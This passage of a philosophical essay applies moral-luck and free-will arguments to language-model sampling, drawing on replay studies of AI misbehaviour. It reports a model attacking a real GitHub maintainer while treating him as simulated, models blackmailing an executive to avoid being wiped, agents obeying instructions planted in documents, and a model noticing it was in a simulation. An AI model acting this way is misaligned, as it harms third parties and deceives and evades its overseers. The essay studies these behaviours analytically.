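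The draws that form the plan do not fit any of Nagel's four kinds of luck well. They cannot be resultant luck, because the model has not yet settled on an intention whose results could vary. They are not constitutive luck either, since the weights that make a deletion 12% likely are the same in both runs. Causal luck concerns how earlier events determine a decision, and here the weights and the text do not determine it.

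Circumstantial luck doesn't fit the first point where two runs diverge, because their situations were identical until then. It fits later tokens better, since each token becomes part of the situation for the next, much as the "No" in the game of 20 Questions steered the conversation towards a car. But this still treats the model's own output as something that merely happened to it.

A standard response to circumstantial luck fails for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Norvin Richards suggested judging people by what they would have done in other circumstances, so the man who moved to Argentina is judged by how he would have acted in Germany. For the run that ended with a question, there are no other circumstances to imagine. If the company puts the model back in the same situation, we can say only that it deletes the folder 12% of the time. Critics of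 Richards's approach already doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would have done, and for the model the only available answer is a probability.

### Present luck

The closest match comes from the debate about free will. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele uses "present luck" for luck at the time of a decision, as opposed to luck in a person's earlier history. In his example, Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a school football game, but a gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob judges that he ought to keep his word, but at noon he decides to delay. If nothing before noon determined that decision, there is a possible world with the same past and the same laws of nature in which Bob decides at noon to toss the coin on time. His character, reasons and effort are the same in both worlds up to that moment, so the difference between the two decisions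 seems to be just a matter of luck.

This is a problem for libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that it requires some decisions to be undetermined. They want indeterminism because determinism appears to take control away from the agent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, if the laws of nature are merely probabilistic, what remains may be "a kind of randomness rather than control". Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, do not need decisions to be undetermined and so have less to explain.

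A model that starts to delete the folder in one run and to ask in another closely resembles the two Bobs. The weights, instructions and text are the same, and the runs diverge at a random draw. The cases differ in two ways. First, Mele's Bobs have exactly the same past, whereas two runs on an ordinary computer usually have different seeds, so something earlier does determine which token appears. This probably matters less than it seems, because the seed is as unrelated to the reasons for deleting or asking as pure chance would be. Second, Bob decides at a particular moment, after weighing his options, whereas a model's plan may form gradually over hundreds of draws that each shift the odds without looking like a decision.

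Mele does not think that present luck rules out responsibility. He proposes that people partly shape the probabilities with which they act, through their earlier choices and what they learn from those choices. A man who has often resisted temptation, for example, may now be less likely to give in. Present luck then operates within limits that the agent helped to set. Whether anything similar is true of a model depends on how training gave it its probabilities.

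### The rollback argument

Peter van Inwagen developed a sharper version of the worry in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). He imagines that Alice faces a hard choice between lying and telling the truth, and that she tells the truth although nothing determined her choice.

1. God returns the universe to precisely the state it was in one minute before Alice spoke, and lets events run forward again. He does this a thousand times.
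2. Because the choice is undetermined, Alice tells the truth in some replays and lies in others.
3. As the replays accumulate, the share in which she tells the truth settles towards some figure, perhaps 50% or 70%.
4. Someone who has watched several hundred replays will conclude that what Alice does in the next one is a matter of chance, with odds that match the share so far.
5. The original occasion was no different in kind from the replays, so what Alice did then was also a matter of chance. In that case it is hard to see how it was up to her.

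Van Inwagen supports the last step with an example about promises. Suppose a man knows that he will have to choose whether to reveal a friend's secret, and that there is a substantial objective chance he will reveal it, whatever he now intends. He is in no position to promise his friend that he will keep quiet, but it seems that he could if keeping quiet were really up to him. Van Inwagen still believed in free will. He also held that determinism would exclude it, and concluded that nobody understands how it is possible.

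Most replies concern the step from chance to lack of control. Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, gives the example of an angry man who brings his arm down on a glass table. Chance events in the man's nerves leave it undetermined whether the table will break. If it does break, he cannot use chance as an excuse, since he did what he was trying to do. Kane holds that a person torn between two options is in some sense trying to do both, so whichever she chooses, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. This explains why Alice is the author of her answer, but perhaps not why she gave that answer rather than the other.

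Another reply appeals to agent causation, the view that Alice herself, not events inside her, causes the decision. The replays would then show how strongly her reasons incline her towards honesty, but she would still cause each decision. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that the same could be claimed of a billiard ball, which nobody thinks controls what it causes, so the theory needs to explain what is special about agents. Compatibilists can accept much of the argument and deny that it matters. In their view, Alice's choice is hers to the extent that it comes from her values. If she cares a lot about honesty and tells the truth in 99% of the replays, she has nearly all the control anyone could want, and the other 1% is a defect.

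Lara Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance* (2013), objects to an earlier step, the assumption that the share of truthful replays would settle towards a figure. Philosophers had taken this for granted while arguing about whether chance excludes freedom. It is guaranteed only if free choices have objective chances, as the decay of a radioactive atom does. A libertarian can deny that they do. If an undetermined choice has no probability, the share of truthful replays could drift indefinitely, and the observer would have no ground for step 4. We can't test this, because nobody can replay Alice's choice.

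### Replaying a model

With a model, resampling from a chosen point in a run comes very close to van Inwagen's experiment, and the step that Buchak disputes is true by construction. If the setup is fixed and the draws are independent, the share of runs showing a behaviour must approach its probability *p*. The typical error after *n* replays is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the probability of deletion *p* at 11.9%, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 3 percentage points after 100 replays and 1 point after 1,000. Even after watching 1,000 replays, an observer can only put the chance of deletion in the next one at roughly one in eight. Buchak's reply may work for Alice's choice, but it does not work for a language model's.

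An engineer who replays a model's output has to use a new seed each time, because with the original seed every replay would in principle come out the same. Van Inwagen did not have to decide whether God reuses the seed when replaying Alice's choice, because Alice's world has no seed.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript of the July incident, and that the model began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models, tested under similar conditions, did so in 0% to 13%. From that point on, the original run was not especially unlucky, since about five in six replays went the same way. But 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained no unsanctioned action, so much of the luck probably lay in whether a run reached such a point, though differences in setup probably mattered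 there too. The gap between 83% and at most 13% comes from differences in the models' weights and has little to do with the draw, so it is something like constitutive luck.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI carried out a looser kind of replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They resumed the run from the moment when the agent was about to submit the harmful change, but they replaced the full text with a summary of the work so far, of the type that agents on long tasks routinely continue from. They also cut the agent off from the internet and had another program simulate the outside world's responses. This replay does not return to exactly the same state, so van Inwagen's argument does not strictly apply, but the researchers could edit the summary and see which information made a difference.

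Researchers made as many as 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Even with all 16 edits, the attack continued in every sample. When they added a section that explicitly ruled out attacking, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers had to leave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of this comparison because its reasoning showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. In van Inwagen's story, Alice cannot tell a replay from the original, but a model's text may contain clues that the model is in a replay, and those clues may change the probabilities that the replay is supposed to measure.

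### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

All this assumes that a model's draw is enough like a choice to make the comparison worthwhile. Keshet (2026) denies this in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from a leading machine-learning conference. He argues from four premises against the idea that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, could be morally responsible.

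The first premise is that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", meaning that the agent's acts express commitments it can justify or disown. We can blame a man who lies deliberately because the lie expresses such a commitment, but not one who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. These examples are convincing, but negligence is less straightforward. Nagel's truck driver failed to think about his brakes and never committed himself to driving with bad ones, yet most people still hold him responsible. A defender would probably say that his neglect expresses how little he cared, but this stretches the idea of commitment quite far.

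The second premise is that such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and an ability to regard actions as one's own. Intentionality means being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog", the thought is about the dog for that person. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistaken belief. Keshet treats a model's output like the thermometer's reading.

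Some philosophers reject this contrast, in a dispute much older than language models. Daniel Dennett held that if we can usefully predict a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it, that may be all there is to having them. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, so anything with the right organisation has it. Keshet answers that successful prediction shows how observers model a system, not what its states mean to the system itself, and that matching inputs to outputs does not establish such a meaning. This will not persuade someone who already doubts that there is any further fact about what the states mean to the system.

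The third premise identifies free will with this kind of agency. Keshet says that free will in this sense consists in acting for reasons and owning the action, and does not depend on indeterminism. According to the fourth premise, transformers lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Keshet argues for this from how they work, as functions that convert text into probabilities, and from older arguments that manipulating symbols by rules does not produce understanding. He concludes that transformers are not fit subjects of moral responsibility, which remains with the people and institutions that build and use them.

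In defending the fourth premise, Keshet argues that a model does not choose among alternatives just because identical prompts lead to different outputs, since "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". This seems right, and it is close to van Inwagen's fifth step. But the rest of the argument does not depend on it. If a developer set the temperature to 0, and the model always gave the same output to the same prompt, every premise would be just as strong. By the third premise, neither adding nor removing sampling could supply free will.

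Sampling does not rule out agency, as Kane's man at the glass table shows. If a system did act for reasons, some randomness in how it acted would not change that, and human nerve cells are noisy too. The title of Keshet's paper is therefore true, but it counts only against the view that variation by itself amounts to freedom. It matters more whether the probabilities from which the model draws reflect reasons.

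### The compatibilist objection

Compatibilists object at this point. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* Keshet cites, require that an act come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The mechanism must be receptive to reasons, meaning that it recognises them in a fairly regular pattern, and reactive to them, meaning that it would act on a sufficient reason in at least some circumstances. Keshet says that his account is consistent with compatibilism but that transformers fail even this test, since statistical correlations govern their behaviour.

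The July replays bear on this, because the researchers changed the reasons in the text and observed whether the behaviour changed. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered correctly that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. On average, it took about four of AISI's edits for such answers to outnumber the others. The model's outputs therefore showed receptivity to reasons, but its reactivity to them was patchy. According to Infobae, when Anthropic inserted an explicit warning about harm to real people into the model's notes before the attack began, the share of replays in which the model started the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

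AISI's 16 edits also supplied information about real people but had no effect on the attack, perhaps because AISI resumed the run when the harmful change was ready to submit. Still, Fischer and Ravizza would call a drop of 70 percentage points after a warning a reaction, and their condition requires only some cases of it. That drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems do not respond to reasons at all. A compatibilist can add that "statistical correlations" and "reasons" can both explain what a system does, just as "nerve impulses" and "reasons" can both explain what a person does.

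Keshet can reasonably reply that the warning may have shifted the probabilities by association, without the model recognising it as a reason. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the model did. His claim that a model can endorse a principle in one place and contradict it in another, without being able to reconcile the two, also fits AISI's findings fairly well. Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between answers and behaviour in six of the seven models in this comparison. When models attacked, their reasoning explicitly mentioned harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave poor grounds for treating the maintainer as simulated, often inferring that he was an AI agent from a project file that is equally common among people who use AI coding assistants.

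A person who talked and acted like this would seem to be rationalising, and people who rationalise are normally responsible for what they do. This does not show that the model is responsible, but it does mean that inconsistency alone cannot rule out responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza's other condition, that the mechanism be the agent's own, is probably harder for a model to meet. In their account, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the source of their behaviour and as fair targets for others' reactions to it. The July replays do not test for that.

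### Sampling during training

Keshet also claims that "[s]ampling is not used during training". This is accurate for the first stage of training, next-word prediction, where the training program supplies the correct earlier tokens even if the model would have produced something else. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs by random draws, as it does in use. A person or program then scores these outputs, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable.

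Developers of recent models rely on this method. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks in which a model acts and receives a score, among the sources of the 481 million transcripts that the company searched for signs of internet access. The LMSYS work mentioned earlier, on removing numerical variation from model servers, had two aims, one of which was to make reinforcement learning reproducible, since the training depends on text that the servers sample.

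A simplified calculation shows how one draw can change a disposition. In the basic version of the method, the training step adjusts the logit *u* of each token *i* by

$$\Delta u_i = \eta\, r\,(d_i - p_i)$$

Here *η* is the step size, *r* is the score, *p* is the token's probability, and *d* is 1 for the token that the program drew and 0 for the others. In the server example, suppose "ask" has a probability of 88.1% and "delete" 11.9%, the step size is 0.5, and the scores are +1 for asking and −1 for deleting. If the program draws "delete", the logit of "delete" falls by 0.44, the logit of "ask" rises by 0.44, and the chance of a deletion drops to 5.3%. If it draws "ask", the logits move by just 0.06 and the chance of a deletion drops only to 10.7%. A single draw can therefore give two copies of the same model different dispositions. In practice the algorithm adjusts the weights and not the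 logits directly, and it averages over many outputs, so one draw rarely matters so much. But this is the same type of luck as in Nagel's account of temperament, because it helps determine what the model is like.

This correction weakens one of Keshet's supports for the fourth premise, the claim that training gives a model nothing beyond the statistical regularities of language, because scores for solving a task or leaving a client's files alone are not facts about how people write. It does not refute him, though. Reinforcement learning could make deletions rarer without giving the model any commitments, and a thermostat would not become an agent by adjusting itself through trial and error.

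Mele suggests that agents help to set their own odds. A model's earlier sampled acts, and the scores they received, shape the probabilities with which it acts later, so the model at least formally resembles the man who has learned to resist temptation. The main difference is who decides what counts as a good result. A child's parents decide this at first, but the child can later question their standards and act on different ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer sets the scores, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whether or not anything in the model's output endorses those scores.

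## When in a run the outcome is settled

Anthropic's replays of the July incident all started from one point in the transcript, so they cannot show how the run got there. If researchers replay the run from every point, they can estimate the chance of the outcome at each one and see which random draws changed it sharply.

### A worked example

The researcher keeps the first part of a run word for word, resamples the rest many times and records how often the behaviour occurs, then keeps one more sentence and repeats the process. Suppose that in the server example the model writes three sentences of reasoning before the command that deletes the folder, and the engineer generates 100 continuations from each point.

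| Text kept from the original run | Continuations that delete the folder | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | 12% | |
| + "The old folder is the largest item on the disk." | 30% | +18 |
| + "Nobody has opened it for two years." | 35% | +5 |
| + "It is probably a leftover backup, so it can go." | 90% | +55 |
| + the command | 100% | +10 |

The changes add up to 88 points, the distance from the 12% chance at the start to the deletion that happened. They always add up in this way because the rates in between cancel out. If *V*ₜ is the chance of a deletion after step *t*, and *Y* is 1 for a run that ends in a deletion and 0 for any other, then

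$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - V_{t-1}) = Y - V_0$$

The engineer can therefore say that five-eighths of the luck came with the third sentence, when the model happened to produce the assumption that the folder was a backup. The command, the only part an administrator would notice in the server's log, added just 10 points. The 5-point rise at the second sentence may be sampling noise, since with 100 continuations from each position the difference between 30% and 35% has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

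The third sentence was a matter of luck because the model could have written a different one. The 35% chance of a deletion just before it is an average over all the sentences that might have come next. Suppose the backup sentence had a 30% chance of coming up. It then accounts for 27 of the 35 points (30% of 90), and all the other possible sentences account for the remaining 8. If one of those had come up instead, the chance of a deletion would have fallen to about 11% on average (8 divided by 0.7).

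In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues proposed that a single sampled token could change the outcome of a run. In their example, a model is reasoning about who the British head of state is, and its answer can depend on whether it continues with 2021 or 2024 as the current year. They expected most other tokens to affect only the wording.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail

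In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four reasoning models, which generate a passage of reasoning before they answer. In the published test scenario they used, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. For each model, the researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning. Another model sorted the endings into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its role, such as finding leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

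On their measure, a sentence matters if the mix of endings changes when a different sentence takes its place. They compare the two mixes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here *pₖ* is the share of endings of kind *k* when a different sentence is used, and *qₖ* is the share with the original sentence. The score is 0 if the two mixes of endings are identical. With only two kinds of ending, both near 50%, a score of 0.002 means a shift of about 3 percentage points. The backup sentence in the server example would score about 1.7.

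At first, all sentence types scored about the same. Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because models often return to the idea a few sentences later. The researchers therefore counted only continuations in which the idea never came back. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", then scored about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten Kyle with exposure, scored higher.

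The self-preservation result seems fairly solid as a finding about sentences, especially since the labelling rules worked against it by counting plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation. But whichever sentence the researchers remove, the model can still read in the prompt that Kyle will wipe Alex, so this threat may influence the model even if no sentence mentions it. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it does not settle whether self-preservation plays a part inside the models.

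The planning result is harder to interpret. A run can end in blackmail without any statement about survival, but it can hardly do so without something that resembles a plan for blackmail. Keeping only the continuations in which the plan never returns is therefore close to keeping only those without blackmail, which explains some of the large effect.

The researchers also chose the original runs by how they ended, which makes fateful sentences look more common than they are. By Bayes' theorem, the share of runs containing a sentence *s* at a given point, among those that end in a deletion, is

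$$P(s \mid \text{deletion}) = P(s)\,\frac{V_{\text{after } s}}{V_{\text{before } s}}$$

The backup sentence appears in 30% of the runs that reach that point, but in 77% of those that reach it and go on to a deletion. A set of blackmail runs has the same bias, and it leaves out every run in which the model produced a blackmail plan and then dropped it. The continuations don't have this bias, so the rate measured from any one point is a fair estimate for that point. The 20 runs cannot be used to estimate how often a model reaches such a point.

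Macar and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. They took 500 runs for each version of a prompt, whatever the answer. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its own effect was tiny because the earlier text had already made a rejection almost certain. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant were among the most influential sentences, and the largest effect of any such reminder was 7.5 percentage points. In this task, the luck was spread over many small shifts, and no sentence had an effect comparable to that of the backup sentence.

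### How early a refusal is fixed

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied a simpler decision, whether a model refuses a request or complies with it. They gave four open-weight models, with between 7 and 20 billion weights, thousands of harmful requests and thousands of harmless ones that sound harmful. For each request they generated eight reasoning traces, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final responses from every cut. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight responses from one cut, their continuation variance is the average of

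$$4q(1-q)$$

over the eight traces. It is 0 when all the responses from a cut agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only eight responses, even a fair coin would average 0.875, because eight tosses often come out uneven.

All four models scored below 0.2 once the first 20% of the reasoning was fixed, and lower at later cutoffs. A score of 0.2 could mean that every opening leads to the less common result about 6% of the time. It could also mean that nearly a quarter of the openings leave both results equally likely and the rest leave no uncertainty.

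The figure may overstate how settled the outcome was. In a related experiment with the same kind of cuts, Ri and colleagues made the models stop reasoning and answer at once. If they did so here too, the score leaves out any randomness that the rest of the reasoning would have added.

A low score at 20% also does not show that the first fifth of the reasoning settled the outcome. If a model refuses a request in every run, the score is 0 at every cut, and chance plays no part in the outcome. This was probably common, since turning the reasoning off left the majority result unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests.

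Ri and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final result from the model's internal numbers at the first token of the reasoning. Given one request that ended in a refusal and another that ended in compliance, the probe ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time. This could mean that the outcome is settled before the model starts to reason.

But the data for the probe contained only one completion per request. The internal numbers at the first token depend on the request and on that token, so they are almost identical across runs of the same request. The token itself varies so little that a second classifier, trained on its text alone, did barely better than guessing. The probe can separate requests that a model usually refuses from those it usually answers, but it cannot predict which of two runs of the same request will end in a refusal. In the server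 example, a probe that always predicted a question would be right in 88% of runs but would miss every deletion.

The probe's success shows that refusal rates for many of these requests are far from 50%, because no classifier can predict 50/50 outcomes better than chance. The outcome of any particular run could still have been undetermined until it was sampled.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

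Both teams found that text that reads like deliberation often has little effect on the outcome. Ri and colleagues looked for points where the reasoning swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They generated 100 responses from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference. This fits the small effect of statements about survival in the blackmail runs.

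The two papers differ on whether the middle of the reasoning matters. Macar and colleagues describe planning sentences as decision points, while Ri and colleagues see the reasoning mostly as completing a course set at the start. Much of this difference probably comes from what they sampled. Macar and colleagues, for example, kept only interview prompts on which the model's answers varied, as their method requires, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, most of which seem to have had a stable answer. The tasks also differ, since a model can plan blackmail in many ways but only has to accept or reject a harmful request.

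A third study, *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on simulated tasks such as banking and travel. In each task the agent reads a document in which a third party has planted an instruction, and the outcome is whether the agent follows it. The researchers restored each situation exactly and ran the rest of the task several times. They then calculated how much of the variance in outcomes came from differences between situations rather than from random sampling.

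The share settled by the situation was 0.91 for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and 0.62 with reasoning, so reasoning left more to chance. In the banking tasks, 66% of the variance was fixed before the agent began reasoning, 78% by the time it was 30% of the way through, 84% by the halfway point and 87% by the 70% point.

The agent followed the planted instruction in 38% of its banking runs with reasoning, so on the scale that Ri and colleagues used, the total variance is 4 × 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.94. The 22% still unresolved at the 30% mark is about 0.21, very close to the level that Ri and colleagues call near zero. Jia and colleagues describe similar numbers as a decision that forms gradually. They focus on situations in which runs came out differently, where the first 30% of the reasoning fixed only about a third of the remaining variance. Averaged over all situations, most of which are one-sided,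 the same process looks settled almost from the start.

The timing also depends on the model. For Qwen3-14B, the reasoning had fixed a 0.30 share of the remaining variance 30% of the way through and 0.32 at 50%, and that share then doubled by 70%. For SmolLM3-3B, the situation fixed only a quarter of the variance, with or without reasoning.

Neither the blackmail study nor the refusal study covers a model that uses tools over many steps, and the blackmail result comes from a single scenario. Both tested only open-weight models, and those in the refusal study are small by current standards. Outsiders usually cannot restart a commercial model in the middle of its reasoning, because many companies neither show the full reasoning nor let customers supply the beginning of it. For the most capable models, this kind of evidence has to come mostly from the developer or from an institute with special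 access, as it did after the July incident.

### Longer tasks

In October 2026, Shen, Tang and colleagues applied the method to agents that repair software over dozens of steps (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*). An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B tried each of 150 tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28, so for 70% of the tasks chance made no visible difference to whether it succeeded.

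The researchers took 47 failed runs from tasks the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. They rebuilt the computer's state at points throughout each run and restarted the agent there, generating an average of 331 continuations per run. They divided up the loss as in the server example, except that here the chance of success starts at the agent's success rate on the task and falls to zero over the run, so the drops add up to that rate.

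In 17 runs, which Shen and colleagues call cliffs, at least half of the loss came at a single step. The other 30 were erosions, in which the chance of success fell gradually over many steps. The step with the largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. At that step the agent was usually doing ordinary reading. In one run, a file search at the sixth step led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 out of 32 continuations to none out of 32.

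This fits a general point in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), that a step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent does later. Such steps are hard to find by reading. When Shen and colleagues asked four advanced models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the chance of success dropped most. At about two-thirds of the marked steps, it had not dropped at all.

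The curves are imprecise. When the researchers simulated their procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, so the "decisive step" is only approximate, even for a cliff. Some of the loss also came from having fewer steps left, since each run was limited to 100 steps and 31% of the continuations ran out. But the overall pattern held for a second, weaker agent, with 20 cliffs, 40 erosions and the largest drop typically 27% of the way through. The researchers also tested the curves by restarting the agent from scratch, with only the remaining steps, at points where the curves favoured a restart. It succeeded in 39% of 240 attempts, against an estimated 26% for carrying on.

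Chance can also affect the outcome at the last step of a run. *Divergent Paths* (2026) studied medical agents that gather evidence and then give a diagnosis. The researchers regenerated the diagnosis ten times from the evidence gathered in each run. The evidence mostly determined whether the diagnosis was correct, but in a substantial minority of the weaker agents' runs, the diagnosis was about as likely to be right as wrong. That share is probably smaller in ordinary cases, because the researchers used only cases that the agents had sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

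### Whether two runs share an intention

Two runs of a model are like Nagel's drivers only if they have the same intention. Whether language models have intentions is disputed. But people expect an intention to make behaviour steady. Someone who has decided to sell his house, for example, will probably still sell it if the first buyer drops out. Resampling a model measures this kind of steadiness in its behaviour.

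By that standard, the server run that ended in a question and the one that ended in a deletion never shared an intention to delete. Suppose their text was the same up to the second sentence, when the chance of a deletion was 35%. The model had no settled plan at that point, and the next draw gave one run a plan that the other never had. This is present luck, as in Mele's case of Bob. Now suppose a third run also contains the backup sentence, but the model happens to check the folder before deleting it. That run had the same plan as the one that ended in a deletion, so the luck that separated them is closer to the twitch in the assassin's hand.

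A model can reach the same outcome in every continuation without intending it, though. If it has confused two folder names, it may delete the wrong folder every time without any plan to destroy a client's records. Looking for a stated plan is not enough either. Jia and colleagues describe a banking run in which a document contained a planted instruction to change the account password. Halfway through the run, the agent's reasoning was about last month's bill and had not mentioned a password. The agent changed the password in that run and in all four continuations from that point. If it had anything like an intention at that point, it was not in the text, and two runs could share such an intention while their stated reasons were unrelated.

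The erosions raise a further difficulty because they contain no single moment of decision like Bob's at noon. If two runs diverge during an erosion, they share a plan only to roughly the extent that the outcome was already settled when they diverged.

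## What is being judged: the run, the model or the developer

Nagel's drivers are two people with separate pasts and futures, and a court's decision about one does not change the other. The server run that ended in a question and the one that ended in a missing folder came from a single set of weights. A closer human comparison might be one man who drives home drunk on Monday without incident and kills a child doing the same on Tuesday. Nobody asks whether Monday's driver deserves less blame than Tuesday's, because they are the same man, with one record. The comparison is still imperfect, because on Tuesday the man remembers Monday, whereas nothing passes between the two runs, and a company could start them at the same second.

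Whether it is fair to judge the runs differently depends on whether we are judging the model, the run, the character that appears in the conversation, or the developer, because luck plays a different part in each case.

### The model and its record

If the engineer is judging the model, meaning the weights in a fixed setup, both runs belong to one record. The corollary of the Control Principle compares two people, but here there is only one model to assess. This model deletes the folder in 12% of runs, and that rate accounts for both the run that seemed careful and the one that seemed reckless. Chance still affects which runs the engineer sees, which limits what she knows about the model but does not make it any better or worse.

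A model's record also differs from a person's. A driver who has killed someone may never drink again, so people care about the order of events in his life. A model's weights stay the same from one run to the next unless the developer retrains it. Without retraining, the chance of a deletion is 12% both before and after the first disaster, so the engineer could shuffle the record without losing any information.

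The model may be too broad a subject, though. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a review of which parts of a language model, if any, we should treat as minds, lists three objections that the philosopher David Chalmers raises against choosing the model. He objects that the model is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently from one context to another that no coherent description fits it. The first two objections seem harmless here, since an engineer deciding whether to withdraw a model wants something that stays fixed. The third is more serious, because wording alone can change a rate so much. The engineer has to judge the model in one setup, or in a range of setups she specifies.

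*This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses an account that treats AI systems as artifacts. On this account, a system stays the same as long as it is as trustworthy as before in each context, whatever hardware it runs on. A provider could therefore swap in a new model with exactly the same trustworthiness profile without changing the system. This standard suits an engineer who cares about reliability, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know which agent deleted the records.

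### The run as an agent

Philosophers who ask what we are talking to when we use a chatbot often prefer something closer to the run. According to the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers's answer is that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Hardware is a poor candidate because different servers may handle successive parts of one conversation, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

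Beckmann and Butlin favour a similar unit, the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the calculations take place. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries information forward by storing sets of numbers for each token and using them at every later token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens.

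Some of what these links carry resembles an intention. In one experiment Beckmann and Butlin describe, a Claude model had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Internal activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model began the new line, and steered the line towards that ending.

If the run is what is being judged, the server example contains two agents after all, but their luck differs in kind from the drivers'. The driver already exists when the child runs out, whereas the deleting run did not exist before the random draw that helped make it the run it is. The draws that form a plan are not constitutive luck for the model, but they come close to it for the run, which had no more control over them than Nagel's envious man had over his temperament.

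This reasoning can go too far. If every draw helped make the run what it is, even a slip in a folder name would belong to the run's nature, and nothing could count as bad luck in carrying out a plan. Treating draws as constitutive only until a plan has formed seems more plausible. The rabbit experiment gives this some support, because it suggests that a plan can be present early and persist. But in a gradual erosion, there is no clear point at which the plan has formed.

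Resampling makes it harder to count agents. Suppose the engineer generates 100 continuations after the sentence about the leftover backup. All 100 share that sentence, and it is unclear whether one agent produced it or 100 did. In *How to Count AIs*, an article about legal responsibility, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this the copying problem and ask which copy counts as the original. The sampling process gives no special status to the continuation that came first. If the sentence was careless, that carelessness is part of every continuation, including those in which the model went on to check the folder.

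A run is also short, and the deleting run was over before the client noticed the loss. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites John Locke's remark that "person" is a forensic term. People can hold someone to account for the past, or to a promise, because the same person persists. According to the article, the billions of brief, overlapping instances of a model do not persist in this way, even when they display similar traits.

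A partial reply comes from Beckmann and Butlin's account of what happens when a conversation moves to a new server. The server usually rebuilds the stored numbers by passing the transcript through the same weights, and the result is almost identical. So an engineer who kept the transcript and the weights could restore the deleting run a year later and ask for an explanation. But the explanation would also depend on random draws, so a second attempt might produce a different one.

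### The character in the conversation

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) attributes the mind to the character the user talks to and treats the underlying model as a simulation engine. Someone who judges the character has to ask whether the question and the deletion came from the same character.

Beckmann and Butlin offer a way to investigate this. They use "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can take on repeatedly. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery, and shifting the activity along one of these directions changes behaviour on unrelated topics. One study prompted three open models to play 275 roles, and for Google's Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the roles.

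A persona can also persist within a run. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored numbers for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards the ordinary assistant persona, leaving the text unchanged. In all ten new answers it called itself a language model.

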